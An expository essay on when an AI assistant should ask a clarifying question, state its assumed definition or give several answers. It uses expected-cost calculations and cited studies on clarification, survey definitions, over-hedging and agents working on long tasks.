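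If the user is only curious, p might be 0.02 and L one minute. The user then loses an average of 0.02 minutes if the assistant stays silent, and 0.12 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading, if the assistant states its assumption.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the extra sentence saves p × r × (L − R) on average, so it is worth including when that is more than the time it takes to read. For the memo, the sentence saves about four minutes and takes six seconds to read. For the curious user, it saves nothing, because asking again takes as much time as the mistake would have wasted.

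The time saved also depends on whether users understand the note. If the assistant writes only "U-3" and 20% of the users who wanted the other rate realize this isn't it, the time lost with a stated assumption rises from 2.11 to 4.96 minutes.

### When a question is worth asking

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a simple game in which a shopper refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and a model has to identify it. The model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. A wrong answer is therefore two points worse than a right one, which is 20 times the deduction for a question, the same ratio as in the memo example. With this scoring, asking a question that settles the matter is better than guessing if the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

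Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked questions in 52% of the rounds where only one item fit the description and failed to ask in 74% of the rounds where several did. Its average score was 0.486, but it would have scored 0.584 by never asking. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding the item to the cart. After training, the best version scored 0.940 and nearly always kept asking until only one item was left.

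That rule suits the game because the model can't state its assumption or give the size of both jackets instead of asking. An assistant choosing between two unemployment rates can do either, so a 5% chance of a mismatch doesn't justify a question.

To use a threshold like this, the assistant needs an estimate of p. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimate it by simulating users. A model writes a clarifying question, answers it several times as different users might, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the answers are spread evenly across the groups, the request probably needs clarification. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations.

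That 20% is probably too high an estimate of p, since few people who ask how many awards a singer "has" mean nominations. The model's own question had offered nominations as an option, which may have put the idea into the simulated answers. The method works better for ranking requests by how much they need a clarifying question than for measuring p.

In a 2023 preprint, Zhang and Choi tested the ranking by limiting how often a system could ask for clarification. When GPT-3 could ask on 30% of a set of factual questions, choosing those with the most varied simulated answers gave 49% of the improvement that came from asking on all of them. Choosing at random would have given 30%. Two smaller Llama 2 models got 26% and 37%, so the method didn't always beat random choice. All three models are very old now.

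The preprint also shows that the value of asking depends on what people usually mean. When Zhang and Choi counted every reading of a question equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the readings that people had apparently intended, clarification raised it from 51.8% to 61.8%. The benefit fell from 18 percentage points to 10 because the model's first guess was often the common reading.

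Newer models still do badly if a developer only tells them to ask clarifying questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user who had one reading of each request in mind. In one example, "senior" employees could mean senior by age, rank or joining date. The simulated user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and replied to irrelevant ones by telling the model to use its best judgment. The table gives GPT-5.4's averages per conversation on ambiguous factual questions.

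| Instructions about ambiguity | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| A prompt written from past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

The instruction to ask prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but the model then repeated questions and asked about things the user had already settled. Conversations became more than twice as long, and the final answers were slightly less accurate. For the third row, Dutta and colleagues used an automated review of 600 conversations to find recurring mistakes and write a prompt to prevent them. That prompt produced the most trouble-free conversations, but it prevented far fewer wrong assumptions than the instruction to ask.

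The test makes silence look worse than it would be in practice. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, so an obscure reading counted as much as the obvious one. A model that always picked a single reading would be right in 31% of these conversations, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's trouble-free rate without instructions. Real users mean the obvious reading more often than the simulated user did. The simulated user also couldn't get annoyed, so the test counts unwanted questions but doesn't measure how much people mind them.

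### Users who mean the less common reading

An assistant that minimizes users' average inconvenience will tend to guess what most people want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines which users this disadvantages. In its mathematical model, each user has a set of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two types with opposite tastes. On each preference, a user departs from their type with a fixed probability. The assistant can ask about some preferences and has to guess the rest, and a question inconveniences the user as much as one wrong guess.

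Suppose an assistant must make ten choices for a trip, and half of travelers always want the cheap option while half always want the expensive one. The assistant scores one point for each correct choice and loses one for each question it asks. If it asks nothing, it gets half of the choices right on average and scores 5. If it asks about one choice, the answer reveals the traveler's type and settles the other nine, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9. But if travelers depart from their type on 40% of choices, one answer reveals little about the others. The expected score with one question is then 4.68, so the assistant does better by guessing.

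Suppose instead that 90% of travelers always want the expensive option and 10% always want the cheap one. Asking one question gives everyone a score of 9. Asking nothing also gives an average of 9, but the majority get 10 and the minority get 0, which means every choice in their plan is wrong.

Park and colleagues then used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test a program that asked whether a person liked some kinds and predicted the rest. They counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess, and four questions gave the best average result. As they gave more weight to the people whom the predictions served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. In their theoretical model, where each question carries a larger penalty, the best number eventually falls back to zero. Some users in that model may still want the opposite of every remaining guess, however many questions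 the assistant asks.

Users who want the broader unemployment rate may well be the same people each time, such as those stuck in part-time work. An assistant that never mentions that rate fails them repeatedly, which is a reason to mention less common definitions somewhat more readily than the average inconvenience across all users suggests. Mentioning the broader rate helps these users and inconveniences everyone else less than a question would.

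The model also implies that a question is most useful when its answer settles several terms at once. If the assistant asks "What do you need the figure for?" and the user says they are judging a job offer, the assistant knows to use the median, and to include bonuses if the offer comes with one. "Do you want the mean or the median?" settles only one term. Under Park and colleagues' penalties, such a question is never worth asking, because the best guess between two options is right at least half the time.

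### What users gain and lose from questions

Much of the early research on clarifying questions comes from search engines, which show the questions above the results. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), Hamed Zamani and colleagues studied how people used these questions in a web search engine. They looked for signs of dissatisfaction instead of counting satisfied clicks, because other parts of a results page can also satisfy a searcher. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people can skip a question in web search and go to the results. A chat assistant that asks before answering gives them no results to skip to, so the search findings probably understate the harm a bad question does in chat.

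In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out search tasks with questions of varying quality. For a search about Bellevue, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by a list. A poor one was about Bellevue Hospital in New York, when the person's task was about the city in Washington.

| Questions shown during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Time in seconds | Relevant pages found per minute |
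|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 | 1.7 |
| One every time, including good ones | 3.32 | 109 | 1.4 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 | 1.9 |

People were most satisfied and found relevant pages fastest when the search engine showed only good questions. Constant questions made searches longer and left people no more satisfied than having none. The groups were small and their ratings varied widely, so the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance. However, in a related study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) similarly found that good questions improved performance and satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones did harm.

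A question from a chat assistant can make people like the exchange more without improving the result much. Tix and Binsted, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, had eight people request short documents from a system built on GPT-3.5. Each person answered three questions from the system, which then wrote one version using their answers and another from the original request alone. About half preferred the version written without their answers. Over 14 runs, the two versions got the same average rating for quality, and the version with answers was rated only slightly closer to what people had hoped for (4.46 against 4.08 out of 5).

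Even so, participants mostly didn't find the questions annoying, and some said the questions had given them new ideas. They saw little point in questions about details they could fill in later, such as their name. The system had to ask exactly three questions whether or not the request needed any, so the study tests routine questioning better than it tests selective questioning.

The best evidence on current chat assistants comes from an experiment with 180 people in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, one recommended lock would arrive in two weeks, although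 the task required installation within one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

When the assistant asked questions, people asked less often to change the recommendation to suit their tastes (11% of cases, down from 19%) and spent less time checking correct recommendations. But they also accepted more faulty ones, and were more likely to do so when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it hadn't (43%). Someone who had told the assistant that they wanted to install the lock themselves, and saw that the recommendation reflected this, was apparently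 less likely to check the delivery date.

Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people became less careful because the assistant had asked a question or because the recommendation fit their answers. Either could also happen when an assistant asks which definition to use. A user who has just chosen between the official and the broader unemployment rate may not notice that the figure is for the wrong month. If one answer in ten has some other error that wastes 20 minutes, the rise in acceptance from 39% to 52% means that asking a question loses the user an additional 0.1 × 0.13 × 20, or about a quarter of a minute, on average. That loss is small, but satisfaction ratings wouldn't reflect it, just as they didn't reflect unnoticed misreadings in the survey experiments.

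People also don't always answer questions, and their answers are sometimes wrong. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health chatbots, only one of ten participants directly answered one assistant's questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them as rhetorical. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people willingly answered 11 to 21 questions about a product they were looking for, but 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description.

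If 15% of users gave the wrong answer about which unemployment rate they wanted, asking the question in the memo example would take 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, longer than stating an assumption. People probably make fewer mistakes with a single question than with a dozen, but the risk of a mistake is still a reason to name the definition in the final answer, even after asking. If doing so alerts 70% of the users who chose wrongly, the average drops to 2.1 minutes.

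### Everyday questions, serious decisions and long tasks

An assistant can answer "195" when someone asks out of curiosity how many countries there are. That number counts the 193 members of the United Nations and its two observer states. Perhaps 30% of people who ask have only the members in mind, but if a mismatch loses them the equivalent of 12 seconds, the expected loss is under four seconds, which is less time than it takes to read a sentence about observer states. So even a fairly high probability of a mismatch doesn't justify an explanation if nothing depends on the answer.

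The opposite holds for a financial decision. Suppose a fund gained 50% in one year and lost 50% in the next, turning $10,000 into $7,500. Its average annual return is zero if the assistant averages the two percentages, but −13.4% if it calculates the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same loss. A user deciding whether to invest could lose the equivalent of ten hours' pay by relying on the zero. Even with p at 2%, the user would lose the equivalent of 12 minutes on average if the assistant stayed silent and 3.7 minutes if it stated its assumption, while reading both figures takes half a minute.

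The assistant can often treat medical figures the same way, giving both a drug's relative and absolute reduction of a risk in one sentence without asking which the patient wants. Reading the second number takes half a minute. The harm of taking a drug for years because its benefit sounded larger than it was is clearly greater, though it is hard to express in minutes.

Asking is most justified in long tasks, because the assistant may do a lot of work before the user sees which definition it chose. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a quarterly report using calendar quarters and finds out 30 steps later that the user meant fiscal quarters.

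Suppose such a report takes an hour to build, p is 0.3, and an unnoticed mistake costs two hours. The options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Never mentions the choice | 36 |
| Names the definition in the finished report | 23.5 |
| Asks halfway through | 20 |
| Names the definition before starting, then continues | 11.1 |
| Asks before starting | 1 |

Waiting until halfway through a task to ask wastes half an hour of work if the agent guessed wrong. It also interrupts a user who has moved on to something else, and the table allows ten minutes for that. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers needed 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs and 30–60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Asking before the task starts avoids this interruption because the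 user is still at the keyboard.

If p is only 0.02, naming the definition before starting takes 0.8 minutes and is slightly better than asking. The agent can write, "I'll use calendar quarters," and begin work while the user can still object.

Late answers are also less useful to the agent. Gulati and colleagues removed a key detail from each task and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents that got the detail at the 10% mark succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, close to the 80% with full instructions. The rate was 44% when they got it at the halfway mark and 40% when they never got it. Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until about the halfway point.

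Asking all questions before starting also worked better in programming tasks. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares coding agents that finished their questions before writing code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. Agents had trouble fitting late answers into code they had already written.

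How much an agent's working time matters depends on whether anyone is waiting. If the report runs overnight, the agent can build two versions, one for each definition, and the user may only have to delete one. But the agent should ask before doing something irreversible, such as sending the report to investors, because deleting the wrong version afterwards wouldn't fix the mistake.

### How context changes the odds

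An assistant can use what a user says to judge which definition they probably want. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who ask for the unemployment rate want the broader one, and that five of those 10 mention that they can't get enough hours at work. Of the 90 who want the official rate, three mention it. Five of the eight people who mention it therefore want the broader rate. The remark raises the chance that a user wants the broader rate from 10% to 63%, so the assistant should include that rate in its answer.

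Earlier messages can also remove the ambiguity. If the user has been comparing U-6 across several years, a request for "the rate" almost certainly means U-6, and explaining the definitions again would be unnecessary. The repeated questions in Dutta and colleagues' tests show that models can overlook what a user has already settled. Earlier messages are a less reliable guide when the task changes. For example, the same user may want the official rate when they start filling in a government form.

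Expertise changes both p and r. A labor economist who wants the broader measure will probably call it U-6, so a plain request for "the unemployment rate" is good evidence that they want the official one. They will also recognize a technical label if the assistant uses it. People new to the subject can't ask for U-6 by name, so their requests are less informative, and a technical label won't alert them to a mismatch. Expertise can also change which reading is obvious. To an accountant, "last quarter" may well mean the company's fiscal quarter.

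Beginners may also be unable to answer a clarifying question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that a user may not know enough to answer an open question precisely, and may just say "no", which leaves several readings open. It suggests letting the user choose from a list of interpretations, possibly with the answers included. For a beginner, the options need to describe how the interpretations differ, such as "people with no job who are looking for one" and "those people plus part-timers who want more hours". A list that includes the answers is a way of giving several answers, so the user may not need to reply.

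Explicit instructions affect different parts of the comparison. "Use the official rate" brings p close to zero. "Make it comparable with the attached report" does the same if the report defines its measure, and the assistant should check the report before it asks. "Just give me the number" mainly makes extra words less welcome. It gives little indication of which number the user wants, so the loss from a mismatch is as large as before. A few words attached to the figure may be acceptable where a paragraph isn't. "Don't ask me questions" rules out a question, but the assistant can still state its assumption or give two answers.

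### Choosing with rough guesses

One objection is that an assistant never knows p or L. It can't look up how many people who ask about unemployment want U-6, and it rarely sees how much a mistake harms them. Putting guesses into a formula could make an arbitrary choice look scientific.

But the assistant only needs to know roughly which range the values fall in. The next table shows which reply is best for different values of p and L when the second answer is quick to produce. The other numbers are the same as in the memo example.

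| Chance that the user means the other reading | Stay silent if the loss is under | State the assumption if the loss is | Give both answers if the loss is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 minutes | 8 to 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 10% | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 to 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30% | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 to 2.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 50% | 1 minute | Never | 1 minute |

The guesses for the memo were 30% and 20 minutes. Giving both rates would still have the lowest expected loss if the true values were 10% and 12 minutes, or 50% and two hours. For the curious user, silence would still be the best choice even if p were five times higher and the loss twice as large.

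The assistant may well choose the wrong reply near the boundaries, but the mistake wastes little time there. If p is 10% and the loss is five minutes, a stated assumption wastes 0.32 minutes on average and giving both answers wastes 0.5, a difference of 11 seconds. Staying silent when p is 50% and the loss is an hour wastes half an hour on average, and even a very rough estimate would prevent that.

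The table also helps determine how large a minority must be before the assistant should mention its reading, which the conversational principles and the developers' rules left open. If a mismatch wastes 20 minutes, a sentence is worth adding when just under 1% of users mean the other reading, and a second figure is worth adding at about 6%. If a mismatch wastes two minutes, the threshold for adding the sentence rises to about 14%.

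When neither reading stands out, a stated assumption is never the best reply. With these numbers, that holds for any loss once p reaches about 36%. This fits OpenAI's two examples. Rochester, New York, is a strong enough guess that the assistant can state it and continue, but "the Giants" calls for several answers or a question.

A question never appears in the table because it is assumed to take 1 minute of the user's time, while a short second answer takes 0.5 minutes. Asking is better when unneeded answers would waste more than half a minute of the user's time, or when there are too many readings to list. The times are assumptions, but for a simple figure, asking would be better only if the question were very quick or the second answer very long.

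The estimate of r is the least reliable, because the assistant's own habits can change r. If most of its notes about definitions turn out not to matter, users may learn to skip them all, including the few that do matter. Suppose r falls from 0.7 to 0.1. With p at 10%, a stated assumption is then better than silence only if the loss is more than 11 minutes, up from 2.4. An unnecessary note therefore wastes the six seconds it takes to read and can also make later notes less effective.

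## Wording and placing the definition

How an assistant words a note affects how long the note takes to read and how many users notice that it concerns them. Often the cheapest way to state a definition is to replace the ambiguous word with an exact one, which adds a few words at most:

| Ambiguous | Explicit |
|---|---|
| The average salary is $50,000. | The median salary is $50,000. |
| The order is for 500 tons. | The order is for 500 metric tons. |
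| Trading volume grew 6.1% a year. | The dollar value of trading grew 6.1% a year. |
| 2024 was 1.60°C warmer than average. | 2024 was 1.60°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. |
| The drug halves your risk. | The drug cuts your ten-year risk from 2% to 1%. |

The drug example doesn't need a definition at all, because the two figures show both the relative and the absolute reduction.

A shorter definition is worth stating more often. Spiegelman and Conrad's study of survey definitions used an estimate that American adults read a word in about 0.2 seconds, so three extra words take 0.6 seconds. If a mismatch wastes two minutes, a six-second sentence is worth adding only if at least about 14% of users mean the other reading. For three words that alert the same share of users, the threshold is 1.4%.

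Some definitions have no exact word that most people know. For the unemployment rate, the assistant can describe whom the rate counts: "In May 2026, 4.3% of the US labor force had no job and was looking for one." The description belongs in the same sentence as the number so that the user reads them together. If the user copies that sentence into a memo, the definition will be included, whereas they would probably leave out a note at the end of the answer.

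If another definition would change the user's conclusion, the assistant should say how large the difference is. For example, "a broader rate is 8.1%" is more useful than "broader measures are higher", which could mean a gap of a tenth of a point or ten points. If the assistant can't calculate the other figure, it can still give the likely direction and the reason, as in "The median is probably lower, because a few people earn far more than the rest."

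### Two poor answers, rewritten

Suppose a user asks whether US unemployment went up over the year to May 2026, and the assistant answers with a silent assumption:

> No. The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in May 2026, the same as a year earlier.

A better answer is:

> Officially, unemployment hasn't risen. In May 2026, 4.3% of the labor force had no job and was looking for one, the same as a year earlier. If you add people who want a job but have stopped looking and part-timers who want full-time work, the rate rose from 7.8% to 8.1%.

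"No" became "Not officially" because the broader measure gives a different answer.

The phrase "had no job and was looking for one" replaces "unemployment rate", so the user learns who the 4.3% includes without reading a separate definition. The last sentence likewise describes the broader rate by the people it adds, so a user who has never heard of U-6 can tell whether they want that rate. If the user is going to cite the figures, the assistant can put "U-3" and "U-6" in parentheses after the descriptions.

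The answer gives both of the broader figures because "rose" alone could suggest a large increase. It leaves out the other four official measures. The additions total 34 words and take about seven seconds to read.

The opposite fault is a paragraph of caveats. Take the user with a job offer of $60,000 who asks about the average salary at a company where nine people earn $50,000 and the director earns $550,000:

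> The average salary at the company is about $100,000. Averages can be calculated in several ways and may not reflect what a typical employee earns. The figure may also include or exclude bonuses, benefits and other compensation. It is a general guide, so it's best to check other sources before making a decision.

The rewritten answer is less than half as long:

> Your $60,000 offer is above the median salary of $50,000. The mean is $100,000, but only because the director earns $550,000. The other nine employees earn $50,000 each.

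The original mentions the important problem, that the average may not reflect typical pay, but it gives no second figure, so the user can't tell that the typical salary is half the average. The rewrite replaces that warning with the median and the reason for the gap. It also begins with the comparison, since the user mentioned the offer.

"Approximately" was removed because the mean is exactly $100,000. The sentence about bonuses was removed too, because bonuses don't change how the offer compares. The advice to consult other sources applies to any figure, so it adds no information about this one and may make the user trust a correct number less.

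### Which definitions people read

When Lind, Schober and Conrad (2001) added a note about live-in servants to a survey question, more people clicked for the full definition, although the note was irrelevant to them. Some of the 48 participants saw the relevant part of the definition instead, such as an instruction not to count anyone living away at school. Conrad and Schober, in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, give the times and most of the accuracy figures for the awkward cases, where the answer depends on the definition:

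| Wording of the question | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 25.9 seconds |
| With an irrelevant part of the definition | 47% | 35.1 seconds |
| With the relevant part of the definition | About 85% | 33.7 seconds |

The irrelevant part took people at least as long as the relevant one, but it raised accuracy by only five points, which could be due to chance. Conrad and Schober suspect that the people who clicked didn't read enough of the full definition, because this group spent no longer on the question than people who had no need to click.

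The researchers knew which part each person needed, while an assistant has to guess. Still, the result is a good reason to work out which difference matters before writing the note. For example, "$100,000, excluding bonuses" states part of a definition accurately but doesn't help the user with the job offer.

People also have to see the definition, and few will take an extra step to see it. In *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, Conrad, Couper and colleagues asked people how much they ate of various foods and nutrients, and put the definitions behind links. In their first experiment, only 13.8% of people opened any definition. About nine in ten requests were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid". People seldom looked up everyday words like "vegetables", although the survey's definition included French fries and potato chips. "Unemployment rate" probably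 seems as familiar to most users as "vegetables" did to these respondents.

The second experiment used everyday terms and 3,050 new respondents. When the definition appeared as soon as the mouse pointer was over the word, 36.5% of people saw at least one definition. The figure was 8.9% when they had to click and 6.5% when they had to click twice. The people who hovered seem to have read the definitions, because their answers for six of the eight foods and nutrients depended on which of two definitions they saw.

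Conrad and colleagues also warned some people that surveys can use ordinary words in unexpected ways and asked them to check. The warning made no difference, as 18.1% of them opened a definition, compared with 16.8% of the others. In the earlier laboratory experiment, a similar warning had raised requests for definitions from 23% to 83%. People answering a web survey alone are apparently less diligent than people in a laboratory, and an assistant's users are probably more like the web respondents. Adding "see the definitions below" to an answer may therefore achieve little.

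The first experiment also provides some evidence that unhelpful definitions discourage people from reading more. Among people who opened at least one definition of an everyday term with a single click, those who found something surprising opened an average of 3.67 of the four, while those who found only what they already knew opened 1.39. The finding is tentative because few people opened any of these definitions and the pattern reversed for technical terms. But it fits the concern that users who see many unnecessary notes will start to skip them.

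Peytchev, Conrad and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing respondents' use of definitions in web surveys*, found that about 61% of people consulted definitions that were always visible, compared with 36% for definitions that appeared on hovering. Visible definitions changed the answers to four of eight questions, and hover definitions changed two. Visible definitions also added about a minute to the time people took over the whole set of questions. The same four researchers had earlier doubted that showing every definition all the time would work better than hovering, because people like to control what appears on their screen.

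Practice questions meant to encourage use of the definitions instead lowered it from 53% to 38%. Peytchev and colleagues concluded that visible definitions are probably better, at least when there are only a few questions.

They also found that the length of a definition didn't affect how often people consulted it. Spiegelman and Conrad got a different result when they compared dense paragraphs with short bullet points that had the key words in bold. The definition of "watching television", for example, was 63 words long as a paragraph and 30 as bullet points. People spent long enough on the page to have read the paragraphs in 29% of cases and the bullet points in 65%. Part of this gap comes from the measure, since a short text takes less time to read. The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of layout.

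The effect on answers was much smaller. Compared with no definition, the paragraphs brought people's answers closer to the intended meaning by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and the bullet points by 0.13. Bullet points combined with a short recording in different words worked best, at 0.19.

People who had only a recording played it to the end 39% of the time when it was a reading of the full paragraph (23 seconds on average) and 47% of the time when it was a shorter, more conversational version (11 seconds). A listener can't skim, so an assistant that speaks its answers has even more reason to keep definitions to a few words.

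### Footnotes, expandable notes and closing caveats

These experiments suggest how well a definition would work in each of the usual places in a chat answer, although an assistant's users have more at stake than survey respondents.

An *expandable note*, which the user must click to read, is the least promising placement. In the example of the user writing a memo, the user wasted six minutes on average when the assistant silently assumed a definition, and 2.1 when it included a visible sentence about the definition. If the assistant puts that sentence behind a link and 8.9% of users open it, the average is 0.3 × (0.911 × 20 + 0.089 × 1), or about 5.5 minutes, even if everyone who reads the note understands it. If users open it twice as often because they need the figure themselves, the average is still 5 minutes. A note that appears when the user hovers over the term would work better on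 a computer, but phones have no mouse pointer. Links are more suitable for details that few users need, such as the full official definition or how the agency conducts its survey.

A *footnote* doesn't need a click, but the user has to leave the sentence, find the note and come back. Guidelines collected in *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* recommend putting definitions where people need them, in the normal flow of the text. For an assistant, that place is next to the number. A footnote can still hold the source and the date of publication.

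Many users will have stopped reading before they reach a closing caveat. *Clarifying Survey Questions*, a dissertation with three experiments on where to put clarifying information, found some evidence that respondents anticipate the end of a question, which would make them likely to miss a definition that follows it. The standard advice for spoken interviews is to give the definition before the question, because people interrupt with their answer as soon as they have heard enough. A user who asked for a number has probably read enough once they reach it, so the assistant shouldn't leave a definition that would change their conclusion until two paragraphs later.

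### Pairing each reading with its answer

When the assistant gives several answers, the user has to be able to tell which one fits what they meant. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata trained a model to list the readings of a request with an answer next to each. One example is the film database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model writes two database queries and labels each with its reading.

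They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a program scores them. The program matches the model's answers with the known right answers and adds up how similar the matched answers are, from 0 to 1 each. It then divides the total by a different number depending on the request:

- reward on an ambiguous request = total similarity ÷ number of right answers
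- reward on a clear request = total similarity ÷ number of answers the model gave

The film request has two right answers, so a reply with only one scores 1/2 and a reply with both scores 1. If a clear request has one right answer, that answer alone scores 1, but adding two invented readings lowers the score to 1/3. Repeating an answer doesn't raise the score, because the program matches each right answer only once. Training requires a set of right answers but no examples of well-written readings, which are expensive to collect.

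Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, separately on two kinds of task. They used the Abg-CoQA dataset for answering questions about a passage during a conversation, and the Ambrosia dataset for writing database queries. They also tested the database model on a third dataset, AmbiQT, which has more complex databases that the model hadn't seen. The table compares the trained model with the same model without this training, given only instructions to list the readings.

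| Test | Right answers that the model found | Model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ambiguous questions | 62.3% → 78.1% | 42.7% → 53.5% |
| Passages, clear questions | 77.7% → 90.9% | 40.6% → 40.7% |
| Databases, ambiguous requests | 22.5% → 82.4% | 30.8% → 77.5% |
| Databases, clear requests | 22.0% → 88.7% | 18.8% → 74.7% |
| Unfamiliar databases, ambiguous requests | 20.5% → 66.9% | 27.2% → 58.2% |

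Training helped the model find more of the right answers in every test, but the model still invented readings of clear questions about passages. Nearly 60% of its answers to those questions were wrong or unnecessary, about the same as before training. The program could run each database query and check whether the results were exactly right, but it checked answers about passages by comparing words, which gave the model a less reliable signal. The mix of examples may also have contributed, because three-quarters of the training requests were ambiguous, and the reward for those doesn't penalize extra readings.

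A model that learned by copying sample answers had the opposite weakness. It answered about 71% of clear questions about passages correctly, but found every right answer for only 20% of the ambiguous ones. The model with the new reward found them all for 61%. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That's reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but a model that invents readings this often would produce many false alarms on everyday questions.

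Three annotators also judged whether the reading explained the answer in 172 pairs, taken from 30 ambiguous examples for each kind of task. The reading fit its answer in 90.0% of their judgments for passages and 91.7% for databases. A wrong answer could still count as a fit, on the reasoning that a user who sees what an answer assumes can reject it quickly. The study didn't measure how quickly or how often users pick the right answer.

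Some of the model's failed readings were only statements that the question was ambiguous, and others paraphrased the request without choosing a meaning. A useful label instead names the point on which the readings differ: "By dollar value, trading grew 6.1% a year. By number of shares, it fell 4.6% a year, because the price roughly doubled." The last clause also explains why both figures can be right.

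The model could list up to five readings. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. Five labeled queries are easy for software to process, but someone who asked for one number will rarely want more than two or three.

### Long conversations and reports

Stating a definition once can be enough for a whole conversation, as long as the definition stays the same. Once the assistant has explained who is counted in the 4.3%, a user who asks "And in August?" needs only "4.1%". Repeating the explanation would waste time, and people may not read it anyway. In the experiment by Spiegelman and Conrad, 55% of people spent long enough on the first question to have read the paragraph defining its term, but only 21% did so on the second, even though it defined a different term. The first definition in a conversation probably gets the most attention, so it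 should be one that matters.

The assistant has to add another note when it changes the definition. Suppose the user next asks how many people can't get enough work, and the assistant gives the broader rate for August, about 7.6%. Without a note, the user could conclude that unemployment had jumped from 4.3% in May, but the broader rate fell from 8.1% over that period. The assistant should describe the new measure and, if the user is comparing months, give both months' figures under that definition.

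The assistant should also restate the definition when the figures will be used outside the conversation, because someone who receives them in an email or a report hasn't seen the chat. In a report, the definition should appear in the title of each table and on the axis of each chart, for example "Revenue by fiscal quarter (first quarter: February–April)", because people often open a report in the middle or copy a single chart. In a spreadsheet or a program, the name of a column or variable can include the definition. For example, "volume_usd" shows that the figures are in dollars.

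A long report may use dozens of measures, and defining each one wherever it appears would make the text hard to read. The writer should define a term in the sentence or table that uses it if a different definition could change the reader's conclusion. A single list near the start can give the formula and source for every measure, so that someone can check the figures or update them next year.

If the choice of definition changes the result, the record should also include the result under the alternative. The AI agents that measured SPY's trading volume in dollars could have added one line: "Measured in shares, volume fell 4.6% a year over the same period."

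An agent on a long task needs a written record of the definition too. It may hand part of the work to another agent or resume the next day without the original conversation, and the report may then use calendar quarters in one chapter and fiscal quarters in the next. The agent can prevent this by writing the definition into the project's files before it calculates anything. If the user changes the definition halfway through, the agent should recalculate the earlier figures. If it can't, it should mark the break on the chart, because a reader who sees a sudden jump is unlikely to look for the explanation in an appendix.

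## How models go wrong and how to measure it

An assistant can leave out a definition that changes the answer, or it can add definitions and warnings that the user doesn't need. A developer who measures only one of these faults may reduce it by making the other worse.

### Recognizing the faults in a transcript

When a model assumes one definition without saying so, this is hard to spot because the answer can look exactly like a good one. A reviewer has to know the other definition to notice the problem.

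An agent's code often shows which definition it used, such as which column it added up or which rows it left out. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports 153 recurring failures across 236 data-analysis requests, even though the workflows ran successfully. The agents often had only the database's structure and contents to go on, while human analysts also use their organization's definitions.

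Excess hedging is easier to see, but a reviewer has to separate it from useful definitions. One way is to check whether the sentence would fit an answer on another topic. In an answer about unemployment, "Figures may vary by source" is a hedge because it would fit an answer about rainfall just as well, while "This counts only people looking for work" is a useful definition because it fits only unemployment. Other signs of excess hedging are asking a question the user has already answered and ending every reply with the same caveat.

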